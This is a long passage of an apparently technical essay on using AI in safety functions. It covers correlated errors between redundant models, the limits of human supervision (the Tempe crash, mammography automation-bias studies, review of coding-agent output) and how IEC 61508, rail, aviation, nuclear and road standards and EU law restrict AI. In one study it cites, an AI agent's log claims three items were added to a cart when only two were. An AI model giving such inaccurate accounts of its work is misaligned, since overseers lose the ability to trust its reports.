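Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. If the weaker model shares every error the stronger one makes, that figure rises to 5% and the weaker model adds no protection. The effect is stronger for better models. The table assumes two detectors that each miss one worker in a thousand.

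| Correlation of errors | Both miss the worker | Risk reduction from the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 9.9 |
| 0.28 | 1 in 3,600 | 3.6 |

When error rates are small, adding a second detector that is no more accurate than the first reduces the risk by a factor of at most about $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors. If $\rho$ is above 0.1, the second detector cannot provide the tenfold risk reduction that SIL 1 requires at minimum.

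The last row uses a correlation measured by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 language models judge the same true and false statements and compared the models in pairs. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers gave fewer errors, but the errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for written answers). In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

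Other recent studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often went to a shared mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that progress in AI alone will not solve the problem.

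These are all language models, which learn from much the same text, so the numbers do not apply to factory cameras. For object detectors, Nagao and Machida give an upper limit on a group's performance that holds however correlated the errors are. The limit is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, because no voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. In a driving simulator, they use this limit to choose combinations of models and cameras whose errors overlap little. Engineers can measure the overlap in the same way for a robot cell, but only for the workers and coats in their tests.

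TR 5469 suggests supporting a claim of independence by showing through simulation that redundant networks have no common failures. Having to show this removes much of the advantage of redundancy. If engineers could assume that two detectors fail independently, about 100 faultless trials of each would put each one's failure probability below 0.03 and the probability of both failing together below 0.001. Without that assumption, they have to test the pair as a unit, which takes about 3,000 faultless trials, as many as a single detector would need to meet the same target.

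Diversity is most convincing when the sensors work on different physical principles. A pressure mat on the floor responds to a worker's weight, so the colour of his coat and the light in the hall do not affect it. Engineers can explain why the mat and a camera would seldom fail for the same reason, but they cannot do so for two cameras with different networks.

### Mitigations that give the technique a lesser role

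A pressure mat that detects everyone who enters can stop the arm without the camera. In the safety argument, the mat then provides all the necessary risk reduction and the network provides none. The engineers have excluded the network from the protective stop, even if they describe the mat as a mitigation for the network. The network can still have the lesser role of slowing the arm early.

Simplex also keeps its complex controller out of the safety function. All the safety evidence concerns the simple controller, the decision module and the barrier between them, and the system would be just as safe if the complex controller issued random commands. In the hybrid ACAS Xu design, by contrast, the network still gives most of the advice on which the aircraft's safety depends. It is allowed to do so because engineers have compared its outputs with the lookup table.

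A team can tell which kind of mitigation it has by assuming that the AI technique always gives the worst possible answer. If the remaining parts still achieve the necessary risk reduction, the technique is no longer part of the safety function, and the team should record its new role and a claimed risk reduction factor of 1. Without that record, somebody may later remove the mat to save money, arguing that the camera has never missed anyone, and make the stop depend on the network again without any new evidence.

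## When a human supervisor is not enough

When technical mitigations don't reduce the risk enough, somebody usually suggests that a person watch the technique or approve its decisions. TR 5469 allows for this in clause 8.2 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), which describes a human supervisor who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges the system's decisions, perhaps with a simulation that shows where each decision would lead. But the clause adds that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can introduce additional risks.

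The clause gives the example of an automated car that drives very carefully on black ice, which drivers can hardly see. The person at the wheel doesn't know about the ice, can't understand why the car is driving so carefully, and overrides its correct decision by taking control.

A little arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the technique makes a dangerous decision with probability $p$. The supervisor catches a share $h$ of these, but also turns a safe decision into a dangerous one with probability $w$. The chance of a dangerous outcome is then

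$$p\,(1-h) + (1-p)\,w.$$

If the technique's error rate $p$ is 1 in 10,000 decisions and the supervisor catches a fraction $h$ of 90% of those errors, the error rate falls to 1 in 100,000. But if the supervisor also makes safe decisions unsafe at a rate $w$ of 1 in 5,000, the total rises to about 2.1 in 10,000, more than twice the risk of the technique alone. The supervisor helps only if $w$ is below roughly $p \times h$, so the better the technique, the rarer the supervisor's mistaken interventions must be.

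Designers can keep $w$ low by limiting the person to bringing the equipment to its safe state. Anybody may press the emergency stop on a robot cell, because a needless press only interrupts production. A car on ice, however, has no equally harmless way to stop.

### What a person needs in order to help

In chemical plants, operators already count as a safeguard in some safety arguments. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* lists the criteria: the person who responds must not have caused the problem, must be able to finish within the time the process allows, and must have a clear alarm, written steps and training. A person supervising an AI technique must meet much the same criteria and a few more.

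A human supervisor needs enough time to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. If a reactor takes 20 minutes to overheat, an operator can read a gauge and close a valve. The robot cell described earlier allows only about 0.6 seconds, so a supervisor cannot approve the protective stop in time.

The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the technique. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an AI agent order a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

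*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can lose the skill to run equipment safely without it. An operator who last controlled the reactor by hand two years ago will be out of practice when the model fails. The operator also needs the authority to shut the reactor down without asking a manager, even if a mistaken shutdown costs a day's production.

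Finally, the alarms or requests for approval have to be few enough to deserve attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents that work on people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when people approve so often that they stop reading. If a supervisor approves 200 actions a shift and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one comes up about once in 50 shifts, and approving without looking is the right decision for the other 9,999 actions.

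### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the times below.

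| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman, but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, and its design holds back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
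| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for relying on her attention and doing little to maintain it. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely watched the camera recordings. The company had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

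The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. According to research the NTSB cites, people become worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails, an effect known as automation complacency. If so, an AI technique's good record may make its supervisor less likely to catch its rare errors. A safety argument that relies on both the record and the supervisor should not treat them as independent.

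About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She could respond to an explicit alert, but the system did not detect the danger from the pedestrian until 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert at that moment would have come too late for a three-second response.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, the only one of these changes that works without anybody paying attention.

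### Experts who see a wrong answer

The Tempe operator was not looking at the road, but people can also miss an error while looking at the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It reports that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

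In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
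| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Some of those cases may have been harder to read even without a suggestion, but every image came with one, so there were no unaided readings to compare.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' judgements with and without AI. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI, then judged the same cases with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% when they could see the tool's output.

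In the earlier formula for mitigations, $q$ is the probability that a mitigation doesn't work once the technique has failed. If we treat these medians as rough rates, $q$ is 0.29 for readers working alone and 0.61 for readers who can see that the tool has marked nothing. The reader therefore reduces the number of missed cancers by a factor of about 3.4 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. An engineer who tested the readers without the tool would claim about twice the risk reduction that they provide with it. Neither factor is close to ten. However, the sample is small, and AI errors were far more common in it than they would be in a clinic.

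### Checking an AI agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects.

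Participants checked something beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often checked the wrong thing. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect immediately, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is right, even when the supervisor is confident.

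Some obvious remedies have had disappointing results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a clearer display of an agent's assumptions and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. An approval screen where "yes" takes one click and "no" requires a written explanation probably also leads people to accept more errors.

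### Where people did catch the errors

People do much better in some conditions. In the programming study, participants readily identified a defect when it made the supplied checks fail and a comment explained the problem. They also fixed more silent defects in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Participants who took longer did better, and so did experts. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

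*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others used online workers with no stake in the answer. This supports the point about expertise, but expertise is not enough by itself, because the screening readers were experienced specialists doing a familiar task.

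Those same readers did better with the AI tool even when it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of these cases with it and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in one healthy patient's images when working alone, but only two did with the tool. A false alarm gives readers a particular spot to examine and reject, which they don't have when the tool misses a cancer.

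AI support can also improve results overall. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in which 12 radiologists read images from 150 women and were more accurate with AI than without it. This result is an average over all cases. It is a good reason to use the tool in a clinic, but how much a supervisor reduces risk depends on the cases where the technique is wrong.

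In several of these successes, something pointed the person to the problem: a failed check, a mark on an image, or the alert that the car was disengaging. In a safety function, as with technical monitors, a device that can detect the worker whom the network missed should stop the arm itself. Without such a device, the supervisor has to search unaided. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's. This keeps their judgement independent, but it means the person does the whole job as well. At the robot cell, a guard would have to watch the opening all day and would still react too slowly.

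### When to claim risk reduction for a person

Process industries have a threshold for such claims. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a safety instrumented system if together they reduce risk by a factor of more than ten, which makes the operator part of the safety function. *Safety Related Alarm*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds that the design must meet at least SIL 1 and that the whole function, including the operator's action, must fail in fewer than one in ten demands. If the alarm and the valve together fail in 1% of demands, the operator may fail in at most about 9%. In the studies above, experienced screening readers and people checking code each missed about 61% of the errors that came without a warning. Trained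 operators with a clear alarm should do far better, but this needs to be demonstrated.

This suggests that engineers should claim risk reduction for a human supervisor only if the person has the time, independent information, practised skill, authority and manageable workload that the task requires. They should claim no more than they have measured in realistic trials. In those trials, the technique must fail as it would in service, including without warning. The trials must use the ordinary staff, displays and workload, and the result must cover the whole chain from the sensor to the safe state. Without such trials, engineers should claim a risk reduction factor of 1, which means no risk reduction.

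Testing for a tenfold risk reduction is practical, because the chain needs the same 29 faultless trials as any other SIL 1 function. The trials should be unannounced drills spread over all shifts, since 29 drills with the best operator reveal little about the others. If the drills keep people alert, the plant has to continue them, because the measured performance depends partly on that alertness. It also has to repeat the trials after a change such as Uber's move to a single operator. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

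Writing "a trained operator supervises the network" into a safety argument does none of this. It also doesn't move the network out of Class III, because it adds no way to show that the network has the required properties. An approval button may move the network from Level A1 to Level A2, since a person now makes the decision, but the table in TR 5469 has the same entry for Class III at both levels.

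The network's class stays the same even if its human supervisor passes every trial. Suppose a reactor's risk must be reduced by a factor of 100, and drills show that an operator with an independent gauge reduces it by a factor of 10. The safety argument may then count a factor of 10 for the operator and no reduction for the network. The remaining factor of 10 has to come from something else, such as a conventional shutdown.

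## How standards and laws restrict AI in safety functions

A team that finds no adequate mitigation, human supervisors included, has a sound engineering reason to leave a network out of the protective stop. Whether anybody can hold the team to that conclusion depends on the standards and laws of its industry. People often describe these as "banning AI", but they restrict it in four different ways:

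- *Advice against a technique.* Developers may use it anyway if they give reasons and an assessor accepts them.
- *No accepted way to show conformity.* No rule names the technique, but the standard demands evidence that nobody can produce for it.
- *A prohibition or a limit of scope.* A prohibition makes the use unlawful. A limit of scope only means that a document does not cover the technique, so nobody can claim to have followed that document.
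- *Permission subject to outside assessment.* A manufacturer may use the technique once an independent body has examined it.

### AI fault correction in IEC 61508

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists techniques for software architecture and rates each one at every SIL. Becker and colleagues point out that the table makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1. From SIL 2 to SIL 4, the technique is marked "NR", for "not recommended".

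Under Annex A of Part 3, developers who use a technique marked NR should set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Omron, which makes automation equipment, describes a similar duty for the hardware techniques in Part 2, where developers must justify using a technique marked NR or leaving out one that is highly recommended. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a template for assessors to check whether the developers' choice of techniques suits the SIL. If the assessor rejects the reasons, the developers cannot claim conformity, but they have not broken any law.

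The row also covers only fault correction, in which a program compensates for a fault in the system. For example, if a motor's temperature sensor fails, the program might estimate the temperature from the motor's current and keep the motor running. Braband and Schäbe quote the explanation in Part 7 of the standard, which describes rules that engineers might derive directly from the specification and check against it. That description fits a rule-based program much better than a trained network.

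The next row of the table covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. It has the same mark from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe argue that both techniques would make a control system unpredictable just when something has failed. They distinguish these techniques from AI that performs the control function itself, which is a feature of the system rather than a reaction to a fault. On their reading, which follows the wording, the row does not apply to a network that detects people in a robot cell.

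Many summaries omit this distinction. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, presents the guidance as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1 and leaves out the words "fault correction". Sovrano and Masetti go further, writing that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Their examples of "forbidden" uses include planning the fuel in a reactor core, predicting nuisance alarms in a chemical plant and deciding when to heat railway points. Some of these models would have no part in a safety function, so the table would not apply to them.

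### Evidence that a trained model lacks

The error has probably lasted because its practical conclusion is often right, though for a different reason. Ladkin calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. The difficulty comes from general requirements that apply to all software and do not mention AI.

If the builder of the robot cell buys a finished person detector, IEC 61508 treats it as a pre-existing software element and offers three routes to acceptance. The middle column below draws on the 61508 Association's template for the second and third routes.

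| Route | Main evidence | Difficulty for a person detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliant development | The supplier followed the standard from the start | Training data stand in for much of the specification |
| 2. Proven in use | Auditable records of copies in the field, the fault history, similar conditions of use, and a failure probability with a confidence estimate | Nobody can list which differences between factories matter |
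| 3. Later assessment | A specification as rigorous as for any other element of the same capability, reviews and tests of all the code, and an analysis of all credible failure mechanisms | Reviewers can read the code but not the learned parameters |

The template adds that a team cannot use an element in a safety-related system if no evidence is available to support its assessment. This effectively bans Class III techniques. Unlike the AI row, the restriction also applies at SIL 1, but it ends once someone finds the missing evidence, without a change to the standard.

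AI tools that write safety software face a similar obstacle. For a tool whose output can end up in the finished program, the template calls for evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A successful history in similar applications can be part of that evidence, but if the history concerns earlier versions, developers have to rely more on validating the current one. If a supplier updated its coding model every few months, each update would make much of the model's history less useful as evidence. The template also lists ways to reduce reliance on a tool, such as checking its output or using a second, different tool for the same job.

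### What the third edition changes

The third edition will probably remove some of this uncertainty by limiting its scope. The 2025 draft of Part 4 defines "software technology classes" for AI, which correspond to the classes in TR 5469. The draft of Part 1 uses them to set the standard's scope, which covers Class I algorithms, and Class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not list Class III. A note mentions that class only to explain that the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs such an algorithm.

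If the final text keeps this wording, nobody will be able to claim that a Class III algorithm conforms to IEC 61508. The standard would not prohibit a company from selling a machine that relies on one, but the company would have to justify the machine's safety in some other way. A certificate for the machine's computer would not help, because it would cover only the hardware.

The drafts do not agree. In the scope of Part 3, IEC states that the document applies to Class I, then names Classes II and III in a fragment with no verb. The fragment could mean that the software requirements cover those classes or that they do not. Part 1 is clearer and makes more sense, since a standard can hardly apply to techniques that have no known suitable methods.

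IEC may well keep the row on AI fault correction. Annex A remains a binding part of the draft of Part 3, and the list of significant changes that IEC (2026) published for the final vote does not mention the row. This is only weak evidence, because such a list could easily omit one row of a table. The corresponding list for Part 1 includes the clarification on AI, so IEC has kept at least some version of it since the 2025 draft.

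Until the new edition of IEC 61508 appears, the 2010 edition remains in force, including its row on fault correction. The route for Class II techniques also depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose third part was still a committee draft in April 2026. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, developers of Class II techniques will temporarily have only half of the requirements they are supposed to meet.

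### Railways

Like IEC 61508, the European railway software standard EN 50128 has a row titled "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and marks it as not recommended. Sovrano and Masetti describe the two standards as equally rigid about AI. In both, however, the row concerns only one use of AI, and the mark is advice.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, published EN 50716 in 2023 to replace EN 50128 and the separate standard for software on trains. Engineers still encounter EN 50128 because signalling equipment stays in service for decades and many existing approvals refer to it. To find which restriction applies, a team should first check the edition named in its contract or approval.

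Railway standards also expect developers to trace each software requirement to a design and a test. A trained detector has the same gaps in this tracing as it has under IEC 61508. For a camera used to detect people on the track, those gaps are a bigger problem than the row on fault correction.

### Aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not ban AI at high integrity levels, although Sovrano and Masetti also list it among the standards that do. It sets objectives for developers, such as tracing requirements to code and showing that tests based on those requirements exercise the code. These objectives mean little for a network that runs the same arithmetic on almost any input, so aviation lacked an accepted way to show that such a network conforms.

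The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, in November 2025. EASA puts these notices out for comment before it decides on a rule, so they are not binding. EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the AI acts largely by itself. The proposal covers data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 for later.

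ED-324 (ARP6983 in the US) is a process standard that the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are developing together. Its first issue focuses on models that developers train by supervised learning (from examples with known answers) and then freeze before installation. It excludes models that keep learning in flight.

Both restrictions limit what the documents cover. The adaptive controller in NASA's modified F-15 would fall outside ED-324 because its network changed during flight, regardless of how well it performed. The networks in the hybrid ACAS Xu design are much closer to what the standard covers because they do not change after training. An applicant whose technique falls outside the documents can still ask EASA to set special conditions for one aircraft design, but must then work out with the agency what evidence would be enough.

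### Nuclear power

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It gives developers high-level principles but does not create new requirements or prohibit any technique.

The newer *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) is more specific about the evidence that regulators expect. It was written by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries, including the Canadian and British regulators. It states that its positions "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning. Most of these positions concern safety systems, the most critical class in a nuclear plant. The members agreed unanimously on every position worded with "shall", and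 most but not all of them support the practices worded with "should".

Several positions rule out arguments that a developer might make for a network:

- *Two different detectors make up for weak evidence about each.* Developers shall not use diversity as a substitute for evidence that each component meets its own specification.
- *Several mediocre systems add up to one excellent system.* Regulators shall not allow claims of high reliability that rest on multiple systems of low reliability.
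- *The system almost never fails.* Regulators shall treat a claimed failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution".

The first two are stricter than the arithmetic for redundant models requires. If two detectors each miss one worker in a hundred and their errors are fully independent, both would miss the same worker one time in 10,000. An engineer who had proved the independence could defend that figure mathematically, but under the common position it would not be an acceptable basis for the claim.

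According to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, operating experience alone does not provide enough evidence to justify a safety system. Records from elsewhere count only if the inputs, interactions and timing match those of the intended use. The task force acknowledges that this is a significant restriction in practice. A model's ten-year record of monitoring pumps in a chemical plant would therefore provide little usable evidence for using it in a reactor.

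One recommended practice restricts the role of complex systems, such as control systems. Developers should claim only low reliability for these systems and provide the necessary risk reduction elsewhere, for example with simple protection systems. A neural network could then help run the plant, with a simple circuit to shut it down. This resembles Level C in TR 5469, although the regulators' reason is the system's complexity, not its use of AI.

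The document is neither a standard nor a regulation, and the US regulator attends the meetings but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use. Its influence comes from the licensing process. At the start of a project, the operator and the regulator must agree on what evidence will demonstrate safety and when the operator will produce it. A technique would therefore have difficulty in licensing before anything is built if nobody could name that evidence.

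### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not mention AI, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from that. Sovrano and Masetti infer that it allows AI, since it does not advise against it. The engineer at Analog Devices inferred that the advice in IEC 61508 would apply instead, at least in theory, but noticed that carmakers were using AI widely anyway. Neither inference is reliable, because the rest of ISO 26262 still requires evidence even without an "NR" for AI, and the row in IEC 61508 would cover only fault correction even if it applied.

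ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism. It is not restricted to particular AI methods or functions. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It adopts many ideas from TR 5469 but not its classes or usage levels, so it has no Class III.

ISO/PAS 8800 explains in its introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk are not possible, because AI applications vary widely and the technology is changing fast. Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the AI elements are safe enough. This allows good techniques that a fixed list would exclude. However, two carmakers could reach opposite conclusions about the same pedestrian detector, and evaluators who are too lenient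 can accept a weak technique.

A project that began in September 2026 aims to set numerical targets in a new international standard for AI safety in vehicles. Chinese and American experts jointly lead the work, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and other countries (王, 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*). Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a central figure for autonomous driving of at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours. The standard is meant to divide this figure among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

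The figure is undemanding by the standards of functional safety. It equals 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, whereas even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. However, the two rates are comparable only if every failure is dangerous, and Li did not define "failure". If most failures make the car slow down and pull over, the rate of dangerous failures could be far lower.

An advantage of the figure is that developers can test against it. By the formula for failure-free testing, they need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred cars could accumulate in under two weeks of continuous driving. If they divide the limit equally among five subsystems, each subsystem may fail once in 50,000 hours and needs about 150,000 failure-free hours. These hours are good evidence only if they resemble later use, so developers still have the problem of describing the road.

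### Self-evolving components in the EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are usually voluntary, but they can have legal effect. Becker and colleagues explain that when the EU lists a standard as "harmonised" with one of its laws, authorities presume that a product which fully follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. IEC 61508 did not have this status when they wrote in 2021, although engineers often used it where no harmonised standard applied. In German law, complying with standards can also count in a manufacturer's favour when a court assesses liability.

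Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 covers machines such as the robot cell. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Part A of its Annex I lists the products for which manufacturers must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but the requirement applies only to those systems.

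Part B of the same annex covers conventional scanners that detect people. The manufacturer of such a scanner may assess it without a notified body if the scanner follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The manufacturer of a self-evolving detector must always have a notified body examine the design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality system, or verify each unit. This rule permits self-evolving detectors subject to outside assessment and does not exclude any technique or role.

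The Regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot might lawfully learn a smoother path within a fixed boundary, but it may not learn to move that boundary closer to the workers. TR 5469 is stricter, since its table allows no learning in operation at Levels A1 to C.

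The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term may cover only components that continue to learn after sale, or it may also cover a trained detector whose parameters are now fixed. The Commission's 2021 proposal was wider and, as Becker and colleagues describe it, would have required a notified body to test AI components that perform safety functions. The final wording supports the narrower reading, but a fixed detector is just as hard to verify on the day of sale as one that continues to learn. A manufacturer of fixed detectors would do well to ask a notified body for its view before deciding to assess the product alone.

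### Residual risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. A separate list adds AI systems used as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supply.

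Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. Their measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable". Providers should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training.

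Under the Act, a high-risk system whose residual risk is not acceptable does not meet the requirements, and the provider may not place it on the market for its intended purpose. The provider can redesign the system, restrict its intended purpose or leave the AI out. If the problem is found after sale, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate.

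Article 9 comes close to making the exclusion argument law, because it requires the provider to justify the system rather than requiring others to prove it dangerous. But it sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, and the provider makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. A detector that misses one worker in a thousand could pass or fail depending on how often people enter the cell and what other protection the cell has.

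The Act permits systems that continue to learn, but providers must prevent feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs distort its later training. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

Rail, aviation and road vehicles are largely outside these rules. The Act lists the main EU laws for those sectors in a separate part of its Annex I, and Article 9 does not apply directly to products covered by those laws. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work.

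The amendments of 2026, part of a package called the digital omnibus, delayed the requirements. They now apply to the separately listed uses, such as electricity supply, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council also agreed in May 2026 to take machinery out of the Act's direct application and to let the Commission add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should check the exact wording in the consolidated text in the Official Journal, because much of the older guidance still gives the original dates and scope.

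This makes the definition of "self-evolving" more important for the robot cell. Until the Commission adds requirements, the Machinery Regulation will be the main EU law on the detector's safety. If the narrow reading of the term prevails, a detector with fixed parameters may reach the market without the outside assessment required for one that keeps learning.

In 2022, Sovrano and Masetti predicted that the EU would harmonise or replace IEC 61508 by 2024, and thought this would most likely open critical infrastructure to AI. The 2010 edition is still the latest published, and the new edition is set to cover AI only where suitable methods exist. They were right that the AI Act does not ban AI from such systems, but a provider still needs evidence that the residual risk is acceptable, and a harmonised standard would only make that easier to show.

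### Techniques, roles and learning

| Document | Technique excluded | Role excluded | Learning in operation | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | AI fault correction, from SIL 2 | None | No separate rule | Advice, plus missing evidence for trained models |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Class III | None | No rule in the scope | Limit of scope |
| EN 50128 (rail) | AI fault correction | None | No separate rule | Advice, plus missing evidence |
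| EASA NPA 2025-07 | AI that is not data-driven | Largely autonomous action (Level 3) | Not the main boundary | Limit of scope, still a proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Methods other than supervised learning | None | Excluded | Limit of scope |
| Nuclear common position (2026) | None by name | High reliability claims for complex systems | No separate rule | Missing evidence, judged by a regulator |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road) | None | None | No general ban | Each project argues its own case |
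| Machinery Regulation | None | None | Permitted within fixed limits | Outside assessment |
| AI Act | None for safety components | Any use with unacceptable residual risk | Permitted with conditions | Legal condition for sale |

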